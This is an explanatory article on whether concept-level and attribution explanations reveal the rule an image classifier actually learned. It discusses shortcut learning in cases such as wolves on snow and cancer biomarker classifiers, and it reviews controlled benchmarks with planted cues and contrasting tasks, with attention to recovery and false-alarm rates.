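# Can concept-level explanations reveal the task an image classifier learned?

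## The question and the terms it needs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Its makers collect and label pictures, then run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels, without specifying how to tell the categories apart. They then measure its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on pictures not used in training. High test accuracy shows that the classifier sorts pictures of this kind well, but not which property of the pictures it relies on, which may be one that nobody had in mind. Concept-level explanations describe a classifier's decisions in terms such as "snow", "stripes" or "round shape". Researchers often offer them as a way to identify that property, but how often they identify it correctly has to be tested by experiment.

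*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, describes a deliberately bad classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. The researchers chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. A classifier could therefore label all 20 correctly by recognising either wolves or snow. On 60 further photographs, the trained classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

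Test accuracy cannot distinguish a wolf detector from a snow detector if the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures, because both score 100 per cent. Even a few exceptions may not be enough to tell them apart. In one study, people saw ten pictures, including one wolf without snow and one husky on snow. The classifier got these two wrong and the other eight right. A wolf detector that misclassified two animals because of their awkward poses would also score eight out of ten. Someone who studies the individual errors may suspect snow, as 12 of 27 graduate students with training in machine learning did, though all of them also speculated about other patterns.

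Choosing by test accuracy can even select the wrong classifier. The same paper compares two text classifiers that sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. One was trained on the raw messages, whose headers and author names reveal the group, and the other on messages from which the researchers had removed many of these clues. The classifier trained on raw messages was more accurate on the ordinary test (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3 per cent against 69.0).

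### Three meanings of "the task"

The question "which task does this classifier solve?" is ambiguous, and much confusion about explanations comes from the ambiguity.

The **intended target** is the property that the makers want the classifier to recognise. It depends on their purpose, so studying the pictures cannot determine it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, in which the waterbirds mostly appear against water. The water is a distraction if the makers want to identify the bird, but they could also use the same photographs to identify the habitat and treat the bird as the distraction.

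The **labelling rule** is the rule used to label the training images. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) varied this rule but kept the same kind of image. They drew 100,000 images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained some networks to classify the objects by shape, others by texture and others by colour. In a well-run project the labelling rule matches the intended target, but the two can differ, for instance when the labels come from captions or records written for another purpose.

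The **learned rule** is the rule the trained classifier follows. The wolf classifier's intended target was the species, and the labels matched the species too, but its learned rule was based on snow. Training supplies images and labels but no definition of a waterbird, so any rule that reproduces the labels on the training images satisfies the training objective.

A **shortcut** is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the intended target. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a network learned to separate drawings of stars from drawings of moons by their positions. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network could also have used the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The 2024 survey calls a correlation between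 the label and a feature spurious, however strong it is, if the feature is outside F, the set of features that the makers consider relevant to the task. It uses the term "shortcut" only once a model relies on such a correlation. This distinction matters for explanations because a method may report a cue that is present in the training data but that the classifier ignores.

Of the three meanings, an explanation of a model can describe only the learned rule. An explanation method takes a trained classifier and some pictures as input. It has no access to the makers' purpose, and the history of the labels affects the explanation only to the extent that the classifier absorbed it. If an explanation contains "snow", that is a claim about the learned rule, and a person still has to compare it with the intended target to decide whether the classifier learned the wrong thing.

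### A current case from cancer pathology

*AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, a March 2026 statement from the University of Warwick, summarises a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* by Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and their co-authors. They examined classifiers that infer biomarkers from microscope images of tumours. A biomarker is a molecular trait, such as a mutation in a particular gene, that helps doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories detect biomarkers with molecular tests, and a classifier that could infer them from a routine stained slide would save time and money.

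The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). The researchers contrasted an "ideal" model, which predicts a biomarker only from that biomarker's own effects on the tissue, with a confounded model, which also uses traits that tend to accompany the biomarker. These traits include other mutations and the tumour's grade, which pathologists assign from how the tissue looks. To find out which kind of model they had, the researchers divided the patients into subgroups in which one of these traits was constant and measured performance again within each subgroup. They also used permutation tests, according to The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'*.

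Mutations in the gene BRAF illustrate the problem. In colorectal cancer they often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a build-up of copying errors in short repeated stretches of DNA, and the classifiers used this association to predict BRAF status. MSI doesn't help to predict BRAF status among patients who all have it, and the classifiers performed substantially worse within subgroups of this kind. For certain biomarkers they scored just over 80 per cent, against about 75 per cent for a prediction from tumour grade alone. The university calls these figures accuracy scores, but they may not be shares of correct answers. The passage of the paper quoted in The ASCO Post refers to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive cases above negative ones and is 50 per cent for guesswork.

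Here the classifier can learn the wrong rule even when every label is correct. The labels record the intended target, the BRAF mutation, but the classifier has learned a mixture of BRAF and traits that often occur with it, such as MSI. A doctor who confused MSI with BRAF could choose the wrong treatment.

Dawood, Minhas and their co-authors reached this result by regrouping patients, which works only for companion traits that somebody suspected and recorded. A subgroup may also contain harder cases for unrelated reasons, so the size of a drop in performance is an imperfect measure of how much the classifier relied on the shortcut. Regrouping does not identify what on the slide the classifier responds to, which an explanation would do if it correctly named the visual property.

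### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Hermann and Lampinen used, has 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The intermediate results, called the network's internal activations, are the input to the next layer. In the convolutional networks common in image work, a layer consists of channels, and each channel holds the response to one pattern at every position in the picture. Channels in early layers respond to small local patterns, and those in later layers respond to larger and more complex ones. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable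 Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found a channel late in VGG-16 that contributed most to the answer "dog" in picture segments with fur.

The last step is usually a plain weighted sum. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, write it for a two-class network as

f(x) = wᵀφ(x) + b

where x is the picture, φ(x) the list of activations that the layers compute from it, w a list of weights with one weight per activation, and b a constant. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. With more than two classes, the network computes a score for each and the highest wins. The wolf classifier had the same structure: its makers took activations from a network that Google had already trained and fitted only the final weights to their 20 photographs.

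The learned rule is this whole chain of arithmetic, and none of the numbers in it is labeled "snow". Any explanation has to translate the arithmetic into something a person can follow, and methods differ in what they translate it into.

### Where and what

An **attribution map** is a heat map that marks the pixels said to matter for a decision. For the wolf classifier, marking regions is enough to show what the decision is based on. Of the 27 students, 12 mentioned snow before seeing explanations of the ten predictions, and 25 did afterwards. The group was small, but the explanations clearly helped because the snow and the animal occupy different parts of the picture, so an explanation that marks the background rules out the animal as the basis for the decision.

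This fails when two candidate rules depend on the same pixels. A classifier that separates red circles from blue squares may have learned the colour or the shape, and a map that highlights the circle is compatible with both. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. They could then read the colour almost perfectly from the activations of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and the shape much less well. This is evidence about what the network represents, but only indirect evidence about the rule it learned, because a property can be readable from the activations without influencing the class score. Sixt and colleagues tested the influence directly on computer-drawn animals made of blocks. Changing only an animal's colour flipped 7.1 per cent of predictions, and changing only the shape of its blocks flipped 3.9 per cent.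 The team designed colour and block shape to overlap in the picture because such overlap challenges attribution maps.

Photographs pose the same difficulty. Achtibat and colleagues computed a map for a picture that a network had classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The map marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether their colour, their shape or both had led to the classification. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) concludes more generally that attribution maps leave people to guess which features in the marked region influenced the network.

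*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, notes that general attributes such as colour and contrast may influence a classification, although a saliency map cannot assign them to individual pixels. When participants saw maps, they mentioned legs, tails and outlines far more often, and colour and background less often. The maps may have drawn their attention away from some of the most likely shortcuts.

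A classifier can also keep using a shortcut when its attribution map looks reassuring. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a cue linked to the label: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. A stronger link made the classifiers more accurate on test pictures with the same link and less accurate on pictures with a random cue. They then used training methods that push the attribution map towards the clothing. Agreement between map and clothing rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on average.

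*Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) takes a broad definition from earlier work, in which a **concept** can be any abstraction, even an idea. For image classifiers, it is more useful to define a concept narrowly, as a property that a person can name or recognise in images, such as a colour, a texture, a part or a background. A **concept-level explanation** explains a classifier's decisions in terms of concepts. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gives the example of a network that mistook an ox for a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the score for "dalmatian", which is a more specific diagnosis than a heatmap highlighting the animal's coat.

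### Four ways to produce a concept-level explanation

An investigator can choose a concept in advance, collect pictures of it and test how strongly the class score depends on it. This test often uses a concept activation vector, a direction in the activations that separates pictures with the concept from pictures without it. An algorithm can instead search the activations for recurring patterns and leave a person to recognise what the examples of each pattern have in common. Developers can also build the classifier to predict a set of concepts and derive the class from them. A method can express its result as a sentence or a logical rule, such as Poeta and colleagues' example, "if beak, then parrot".

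Concept methods have already been applied to pathology slides. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* combines a test of named concepts with a search for clusters of similar image patches. Most of the associations it reports between tissue features and biomarkers were already known. In one exception, the classifiers mostly called patches from mucinous tumours negative for hormone receptors, whereas other studies find these tumours mostly positive. Given the Warwick results, the familiar associations are weaker evidence that the classifiers learned the biomarkers than they may appear. Tumour grade is also a feature that pathologists know well, but a classifier that relies on grade has not learned the biomarker.

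An explanation in words does not necessarily show what the classifier responds to. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) divides a picture into regions, assigns each region one of eight sizes and one of six geometric types, and generates sentences such as "a large elongated structure and a small circular region support the prediction". It estimates a region's contribution by replacing regions with uniform grey in many combinations and recording how the class score changes. The grey removes a region's colour along with its outline. If a classifier responded only to red, and the red object happened to be round, the explanation would attribute the prediction to a circular region.

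## How a controlled test fixes the right answer

A colour rule and a shape rule sort red circles and blue squares the same way. More generally, let f and g be two rules that assign the same class to every training picture but disagree about at least one picture outside the training set. The training labels then contain no information about which rule a network has learned. E(f, P) denotes the output of an explanation method applied to a classifier that follows f. P is the **probe set**, the pictures the investigator runs the method on, which may differ from the training pictures.

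The method recovers the task only if E(f, P) and E(g, P) differ, because identical explanations give no way to tell two classifiers apart. A reader who sees one of the two explanations without knowing its source must also be able to say which rule it describes. Two heat maps that differ by a faint shade would not be enough. Networks trained on the same pictures from different random starting values end up with different weights and explanations, even if they follow the same rule. The gap between E(f, P) and E(g, P) therefore has to exceed the gaps among networks that all follow f.

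### Two cues, four kinds of picture

Suppose researchers draw circles and squares on blue or green backgrounds and label the pictures by shape, with class A for circles and class B for squares. If every circle is on blue and every square on green, a shape rule and a background rule both score 100 per cent. Now let the background agree with the shape in only 95 per cent of the pictures:

| Picture | Share of pictures | Shape rule | Background rule |
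|---|---|---|---|
| Circle on blue | 47.5% | A | A |
| Square on green | 47.5% | B | B |
| Circle on green | 2.5% | A | B |
| Square on blue | 2.5% | B | A |

The shape rule still scores 100 per cent and the background rule scores 95. The whole difference comes from green circles and blue squares, where the cues conflict. A test of 1,000 pictures has only 50 of these.

A classifier that is right about blue circles and green squares can still answer A or B for green circles, and A or B for blue squares, so it could be following any of four rules. The first two rules are to go by shape or by background. The other two combine shape and background: one answers A only for blue circles, and the other answers A for everything except green squares. Each combined rule scores 97.5 per cent. If the researchers test with equal numbers of all four kinds of picture, the shape rule scores 100 per cent,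 the background rule 50 and the combined rules 75. To tell the combined rules apart, the researchers have to look at the errors on green circles and blue squares separately.

The probe set matters for the same reason. If it contains only circles on blue and squares on green, a method that relies solely on the classifier's answers to these pictures returns the same output for all four rules. A method that greys out regions avoids this limit because it creates new pictures, such as a circle on grey. But no training picture had a grey background, so the classifier's answer may have little to do with how it treats blue and green. Methods that read the internal activations can return different outputs for different rules, but the investigator may be unable to name what they found. In this probe set, any direction in the activations that separates blue from green also separates circles from squares.

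The same arithmetic applies to the clothing pictures of Dembinsky and colleagues, which have ten classes. The cue matches the class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the 20,000 training pictures. At the strongest setting, a classifier that followed only the cue would score 95 per cent on test pictures that keep the link and 10 per cent on test pictures with random cues. A classifier that recognised only the clothing would score about the same on both. For part of their analysis, the team computed explanations on the 5,000 test pictures that keep the link. With a 95 per cent match, only about 250 of these carry a cue from the wrong class, so an average over the set mostly reflects pictures where the cue and the clothing point to the same class.

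### Planting the cue

A controlled test needs attributes that researchers can set independently of each other. A drawing program can put any shape on any background, and the generator behind Sixt and colleagues' block animals works this way. Researchers who want more realistic pictures often add a cue, such as a watermark or a coloured block, to existing photographs. They then control only the cue they added, so the photographs may contain other shortcuts.

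The researchers train a classifier on pictures in which the cue is linked to the label. To check that it uses the cue, they intervene by changing or removing the cue, leaving everything else as it was, and record the effect on its answers. They also train a control classifier on pictures in which the cue is absent or unrelated to the label. Finally, they run the explanation method on both classifiers with the same probe set and score its outputs against the rule that the intervention established.

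Planting the cue at several rates gives a more detailed comparison. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which introduces a concept method of the same name, uses a block of solid colour at a fixed position, with one colour per class. Its 11 classifiers differ in how many of their training pictures contain the block, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. A classifier that relies on the block should do worse on pictures without it, and a faithful method should then assign less importance to the real concepts. Performance without the block and the importance of the real concepts did fall together, with a correlation of 0.85 on a collection of faces and 0.82 on one of everyday scenes.

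This is evidence that the method's output follows changes in the classifier, but not that it reveals the task the classifier learned. If the importance of every facial feature shrinks, a reader can conclude that the classifier relies on something else, but can't tell that it is a coloured block.

### Checking that the classifier learned the cue

A network may ignore a planted cue, for instance because the intended target is easier to learn. An explanation that omits the cue is then correct, but a researcher who hadn't checked whether the network used the cue would count the omission as an error.

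Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested sound classifiers in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, using a design that would work equally well for images. They trained one classifier on recordings in which a target sound occurs together with another sound, such as applause with laughter, and a matching classifier on recordings of the target without the second sound. Their explanation method extracts the stretches of sound that most affect the classifier's output, has six audio-language models describe them, and keeps the concepts that at least three models agree on.

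To find out which cues the classifiers had learned, the team tested them on clips with and without sound. The figures below are recall in per cent, averaged over the target class and all other clips.

| Target and planted cue | Trained with the cue: cue present → absent | Trained without the cue: cue present → absent | Concept reported for the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3 → 86.8 | 80.1 → 89.9 | "Laughter" |
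| Dog, clock | 79.1 → 79.7 | 82.1 → 85.6 | none |
| Bird, wind | 88.9 → 71.3 | 84.5 → 76.2 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7 → 76.7 | 81.3 → 80.7 | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7 → 57.9 | 82.9 → 82.9 | "Speaking" |

Four of the five classifiers trained with a cue did significantly worse without it. The dog classifier, whose cue was a clock, did not (p = 0.433), so the team treated the clock as a cue it had not learned. The method clearly identified three of the four learned cues, but its output described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. Without the test of whether each cue had been learned, the clock's absence from the explanation would have counted as another failure.

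One weakness of this check is that the clips with and without a cue are different recordings, so recall may drop for reasons other than the missing cue. The bird classifier trained without wind also did 8.3 points better on the windy clips, which suggests that these recordings were easier. That could account for nearly half of the 17.6-point drop that the verdict about wind is based on. Adding wind to a recording that lacks it, and changing nothing else, would be a cleaner intervention. The result for the dog classifier also doesn't prove that it ignores clocks, because there were only about 50 test clips per class and the margin of error on each recall figure for this classifier is 6.6 points.

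Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, met a similar problem with pictures. They wanted to know whether a method that splits a network's activations into concepts also separates a shortcut from the intended target. For this they turned to Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which the background mostly matches the type of bird. The planned score was

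(a_removed − a_biased) / (a_balanced − a_biased)

where a_biased is the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on activations from the photographs with the correlation, a_balanced the accuracy of one trained on photographs without it, and a_removed the accuracy after deleting the concepts that carry the background. A score of 1 means that the deletion repaired all the damage.

The three networks in the study, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to have learned the correlation. If they hadn't, it would hardly lower their accuracy, and the score would divide by a number close to zero. In a hypothetical case where a_biased is 94.8 per cent and a_balanced is 95.0, a chance fluctuation of 0.4 points in a_removed moves the score by 2. The team found the score noisy and uninformative and left it out of the evaluation. Waterbirds is a familiar test case for shortcuts, but this result suggests that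 researchers can't assume a given network trained on it has learned its shortcut.

### One watermark in three roles

Once the check has shown that a classifier uses the cue, comparing it with the control classifier shows whether the explanation depends on that use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, designed such a comparison around a well-known success. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a class score back through the layers to the pixels, to a classifier that separated horses from cars. The attribution map marked a photographer's watermark that appeared more often in one class than the other, so it seemed to have exposed a shortcut. Clark and colleagues tested whether a map would mark a watermark even if the classifier did not use it.

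They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures have a translucent watermark over part of the image. In the balanced version, half of the pictures of each animal have the watermark, so it carries no information about the class. The third version has no watermarks. They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the data and five random starting points, and tested every network on pictures from all three versions.

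The classifiers trained on confounded pictures learned the shortcut. Their area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 92 per cent on confounded test pictures but 79 per cent on balanced ones. The classifiers trained on balanced pictures scored about 89 per cent on every test set.

Next the team applied five attribution methods to all the classifiers, using the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark and about 2 for pictures with one, whichever version the classifier had trained on. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. The type of training pictures, confounded or balanced, explained 2 to 3 per cent. That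 small difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but nobody could detect it by looking at a single map.

The balanced classifiers may need to detect the watermark in order to subtract it from the animal underneath. Statisticians call a variable with this function a suppressor. An attribution method that marks a suppressor is correct about what the network computes, but a reader who takes the mark for a shortcut is mistaken. Suppression can't explain the results for classifiers trained without any watermarks, because they had no opportunity to learn such a correction. Their maps gave the watermark even more importance than the other classifiers' maps did.

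Clark and colleagues conclude that the main influence is salience, meaning how strongly a structure's brightness or sharp edges make it stand out in the test picture. An edge-detection filter, which has no access to any classifier, produced similar maps. The team then reversed the numerical code for colours, so that white was stored as 0 instead of 1, and retrained the classifiers. The pictures looked the same and the classifiers performed about as well as before. Yet two of the five methods now assigned the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present, and a third did so in two of the three training conditions. An explanation that depends on how colours are coded is weak evidence of the rule a classifier has learned.

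A second experiment used the brightness of the whole picture as the cue, with 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, the team darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Classifiers trained on this version scored 97 per cent on confounded test pictures but 64 per cent on balanced ones, so they relied heavily on brightness. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to the lightness channel in brighter test pictures, however the classifier had been trained. The fifth, an older method called deconvolution, assigned more importance to lightness in darkened and brightened pictures only if the classifier had learned the shortcut.

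The study covers one standard type of convolutional network and uses every method's default settings. It tests attribution maps but no concept methods, though a concept method that starts from an attribution map may have the same problem. The study also suggests that controlled tests should avoid conspicuous cues. As Clark and colleagues point out, such a cue can make a method look better than it is, because the method would have marked the cue anyway.

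### SMERF and FunnyBirds

An earlier design avoids the question of which rule the network will learn. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) presents SMERF, a framework that generates small black pictures with up to three white objects. The letter can be A, B or absent, and a large box and a small box can each be present or absent, which gives 12 combinations. The researchers choose a rule, label each combination accordingly and train on all the combinations that the rule covers. These include pictures in which the cues conflict, so a background-style shortcut no longer fits the labels. They confirmed that the networks had learned the chosen rule by testing them on new pictures of each combination and by comparing pictures that differ in a single object.

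Two of the seven rules each depend on a single object, such as whether the large box is present. The other five combine objects. In one, the answer depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. Such rules are plausible for real classifiers too. For example, a network might identify a baseball bat by the bat itself in some pictures and by a glove and a batter in others.

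For the one-object rules, most of the attribution methods placed more than half of the total importance on the right object on average, but four did not. Results got worse as more irrelevant objects appeared, even under the same rule. For the combined rules, most averages fell below one half. Only one method put more than half of the importance on the right objects in every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant ones, and only for one of the five combined rules. Integrated gradients, among the best methods in the comparison, marked practically every object under every rule, so E(f, P) and E(g, P) looked alike to a reader. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst cases got even worse, including those for the one-object rules.

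*FunnyBirds* (2023) measures the importance of parts directly instead of prescribing a rule. Its 50,500 computer-drawn pictures show 50 invented bird species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. The test deletes one part from a picture and records how far the classifier's output drops (Computer Vision News, 2023). It treats a larger drop as a sign of greater importance. Every complete bird has all five parts, so deleting one never turns a bird into another valid species.

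The main results, according to Computer Vision News, are that some architectures were easier to explain than others and that the ranking of the explanation methods may change from one architecture to another. A method that did well on one network would therefore need a new test on the next.

Deleting parts one at a time can miss parts that a classifier uses. If it can recognise a species by either its beak or its wings, removing one may change almost nothing even though the classifier uses both. Deletion also removes a part's colour together with its shape, as greying out a region does. Generators with finer control could vary the two separately. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical dataset in which parameters completely control the synthetic images, to test whether a model reaches its diagnosis through the right attributes.

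Most controlled tests establish the right answer less firmly. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 test designs for images. In 12 of them, researchers train a network to detect a certain element and expect a correct explanation to lie within that element. The review puts SMERF in this group, although Kim and colleagues also checked what their networks had learned. FunnyBirds is the only design that defines the right answer by intervention. The studies disagree about which explanation method is best, and they provide little evidence about concepts. Researchers applied methods that explain a finished network 121 times, and only one of those applications involved TCAV, the best-known test of named concepts.

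Even a well-designed test has limited reach, since invented birds and white boxes are much simpler than tissue slides. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which generates test data for classifiers built around concepts, suggests using such data to diagnose models rather than rank them. Researchers can trace a result to its cause by changing one factor at a time, and can expect the result to carry over to real tasks that share the same mechanism. However, accuracy may be lower on real data.

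### Recovery rates and false alarms

In a hypothetical test, researchers train 50 classifiers that rely on a planted cue and 50 controls that do not. An explanation method flags 45 of the classifiers that rely on the cue and 20 of the controls. Its recovery rate is 90 per cent, but 20 of its 65 flags, or 31 per cent, are false alarms. The recovery rate alone is not enough to judge a method, because a method that flagged every classifier would score 100 per cent without distinguishing the two groups.

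The share of wrong flags also depends on how common the shortcut is. If r is the recovery rate, a the false-alarm rate among clean classifiers and π the proportion of classifiers that rely on the shortcut, the share is

(1 − π)a / (πr + (1 − π)a)

In the example, π is one half. If only 10 of 100 classifiers relied on the shortcut, a method with the same rates would flag 9 of those 10 and 36 of the 90 clean ones, so 80 per cent of its flags would be wrong. The recovery rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a flag. Flagging a classifier also falls short of correctly describing its rule. In the example with circles and squares, a reader guessing among the four possible rules would be right a quarter of the time, so a success rate has to be compared with that figure.

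In Clark and colleagues' experiment, an investigator who suspected a shortcut whenever the watermark stood out on the map would catch the confounded classifiers, but would also wrongly suspect the balanced ones and those trained without watermarks. Leaving out the false-alarm rate could hide these errors.

Control classifiers can measure a method's false-alarm rate only if the probe set makes a false alarm possible. Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms and note that "laughter" is missing from the concepts for the applause classifier trained without laughter. But the clips explained for that classifier appear to have contained no laughter, so the method had none to report. The dog classifier is therefore the only case in which the planted sound was present but apparently unused.

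The scoring was also lenient. A clean classifier's explanation passed if it included the target sound, even if it also included other concepts. For applause, the others were "Beep", "Crowd Noise" and "Explosion". The team attributes the last to applause being mistaken for an explosion, and suggests that the beep and the crowd noise may reflect real shortcuts in the recordings. But the team did not intervene on either sound, so both could equally be false alarms.

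*ICON decomposition* (2026) comes closer to measuring both kinds of error for a concept method. It adds a microscope lens to photographs of skin lesions at different rates and compares ten classifiers, one of them trained without the lens. All ten are tested on the same probe set, in which 10 per cent of the melanoma pictures show the lens, so the method could raise a false alarm even for the clean classifier. The importance of "microscope" rises from about 0 per cent for the clean classifier to 43 per cent as the rate increases. Three other concept methods showed only subtle and inconsistent differences between the clean classifier and one trained with the lens at a rate of 40 per cent. These figures come from the paper that introduces the method, and "microscope" was on the list of concepts from the start. A single clean classifier is also too few to estimate how often the method raises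 false alarms.

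## Classifiers trained on the same images for different tasks

A planted cue fits the labels as well as the intended target does, so researchers have to find out after training which one the network learned. They can avoid much of this uncertainty by training networks on the same pictures with different labels. Suppose every picture shows an object in a scene, and knowing the object does not help predict the scene. If one network learns to label the object and another the scene, each has to use the feature it was trained to label. An explanation method that reveals the task should therefore describe the two networks differently, even on identical pictures. This test is easier to pass than exposing a shortcut, because training penalises the wrong rule, so a method that fails it is unlikely to do better with shortcuts.

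### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a collection of this kind, called BAM. They cut ten kinds of object, such as backpacks, birds and dogs, out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, bamboo forests and corn fields. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 pictures. The researchers trained one ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on the object labels and another on the scene labels. They then removed the object or the scene and measured accuracy again:

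| Test pictures | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. Each classifier needs the part of the picture it was trained to classify and is slightly more accurate when the other part is removed, so there is little doubt about which part each one uses.

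To compare explanation methods, Yang and Kim define a contrast score for a concept c:

G_c(f₁, X) − G_c(f₂, X)

Here f₁ is the classifier for which c should matter more, f₂ is the one for which it should matter less, and G_c(f, X) is the average importance the method gives to c in the images from X that f classifies correctly. For a heat map, this is the average value over the object's pixels, with each map scaled between 0 and 1. The score is a difference because a method that returned blank maps would otherwise look perfect at ignoring irrelevant objects. A method that marks the dog equally strongly for both classifiers scores zero, even if each map looks sensible by itself.

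The comparison included six attribution methods and one concept method, TCAV, which tests named concepts. To define the concept "dog", Yang and Kim used 100 pictures with a pasted dog and 100 scenes with no pasted object. TCAV had the highest contrast score, followed by Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse heat map from the last convolutional layer, and then SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation tended to produce similar maps whatever the classifier had learned. Yang and Kim could not rank the methods by looking at the maps for a single picture.

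This is a good result for a concept method, but TCAV had a large advantage because it was given the concepts to test. An investigator can infer from a low score for "dog" that the scene classifier does not depend on dogs, but not that it recognises scenes. To discover that, they would have to think of testing "bamboo" or "bed" as well. Yang and Kim also trained only one network for each set of labels, so their comparison does not show how much the scores vary between networks that learned the same task.

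The researchers also tested whether the methods could detect a shortcut. They trained ten more networks to classify scenes, using pictures in which dogs appeared in every bamboo forest and in all pictures of zero to nine other scene classes. Dogs are a reliable cue for bamboo forests if they appear in no other class, but useless if they appear in every class. When the researchers removed the dogs, accuracy on bamboo forests fell by 14 to 21 points for the six networks trained with dogs in up to six classes in total. It changed by no more than 2 points for the other four. TCAV followed these drops most closely, again with Grad-CAM just behind, and the other methods responded much less. The drops form two clusters rather than a steady decline, so a method could achieve a high correlation just by separating the six networks from the other four. That separation is still useful, because an investigator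 wants to know which networks use a shortcut.

Two further scores measure false alarms within a single classifier. One measures whether a pasted object gets less importance than the piece of scene it covers. For the other, the researchers add a dog-like patch, adjusted so that the classifier's output barely changes, and check whether the method marks it as important. Neither score applies to TCAV, which describes a whole class rather than a single picture. The plain gradient, the simplest of the attribution methods, did well on both but had a low contrast score. A method can therefore be good at ignoring irrelevant objects and still produce much the same map for two classifiers with different tasks.

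### A digit and a garment on one canvas

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, ran a similar test with newer networks. Their classifiers are based on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, and choose a class by comparing the picture with the class names. The team wanted such classifiers to produce heat maps without training each one to do so. They trained one copy of CLIP to classify photographs, and a second copy to classify the same photographs and also reproduce heat maps from an established method. They then subtracted the first copy's weights from the second's. They can scale down the differences and add them to any other classifier that started from the same CLIP network.

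The list comes from a single task, recognising the main object in a photograph, so it might produce heat maps that suit only that task. To check this, the team placed a handwritten digit and a small picture of a garment at random, non-overlapping positions on one canvas. They trained two classifiers on the same 12,000 pictures, one to name the digit and the other to name the garment. On 2,000 test pictures, the digit classifier was right 99.3 per cent of the time and the garment classifier 92.0 per cent. The team then added the same list of differences to both classifiers and computed heat maps for the test pictures.

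Each map divides the canvas into 49 patches. Yoshikawa and colleagues took the five most important patches, or fewer if the object covered fewer than five, and counted how many lay on each object. For the digit classifier, 56.8 per cent lay on the digit, which covers 15.2 per cent of the canvas. For the clothing classifier, 91.6 per cent lay on the garment, which covers 22.2 per cent. The pictures and the added list were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the classifiers. It could come from their training or from the class names, which are part of a CLIP classifier. The researchers credit both, but this experiment does not separate them.

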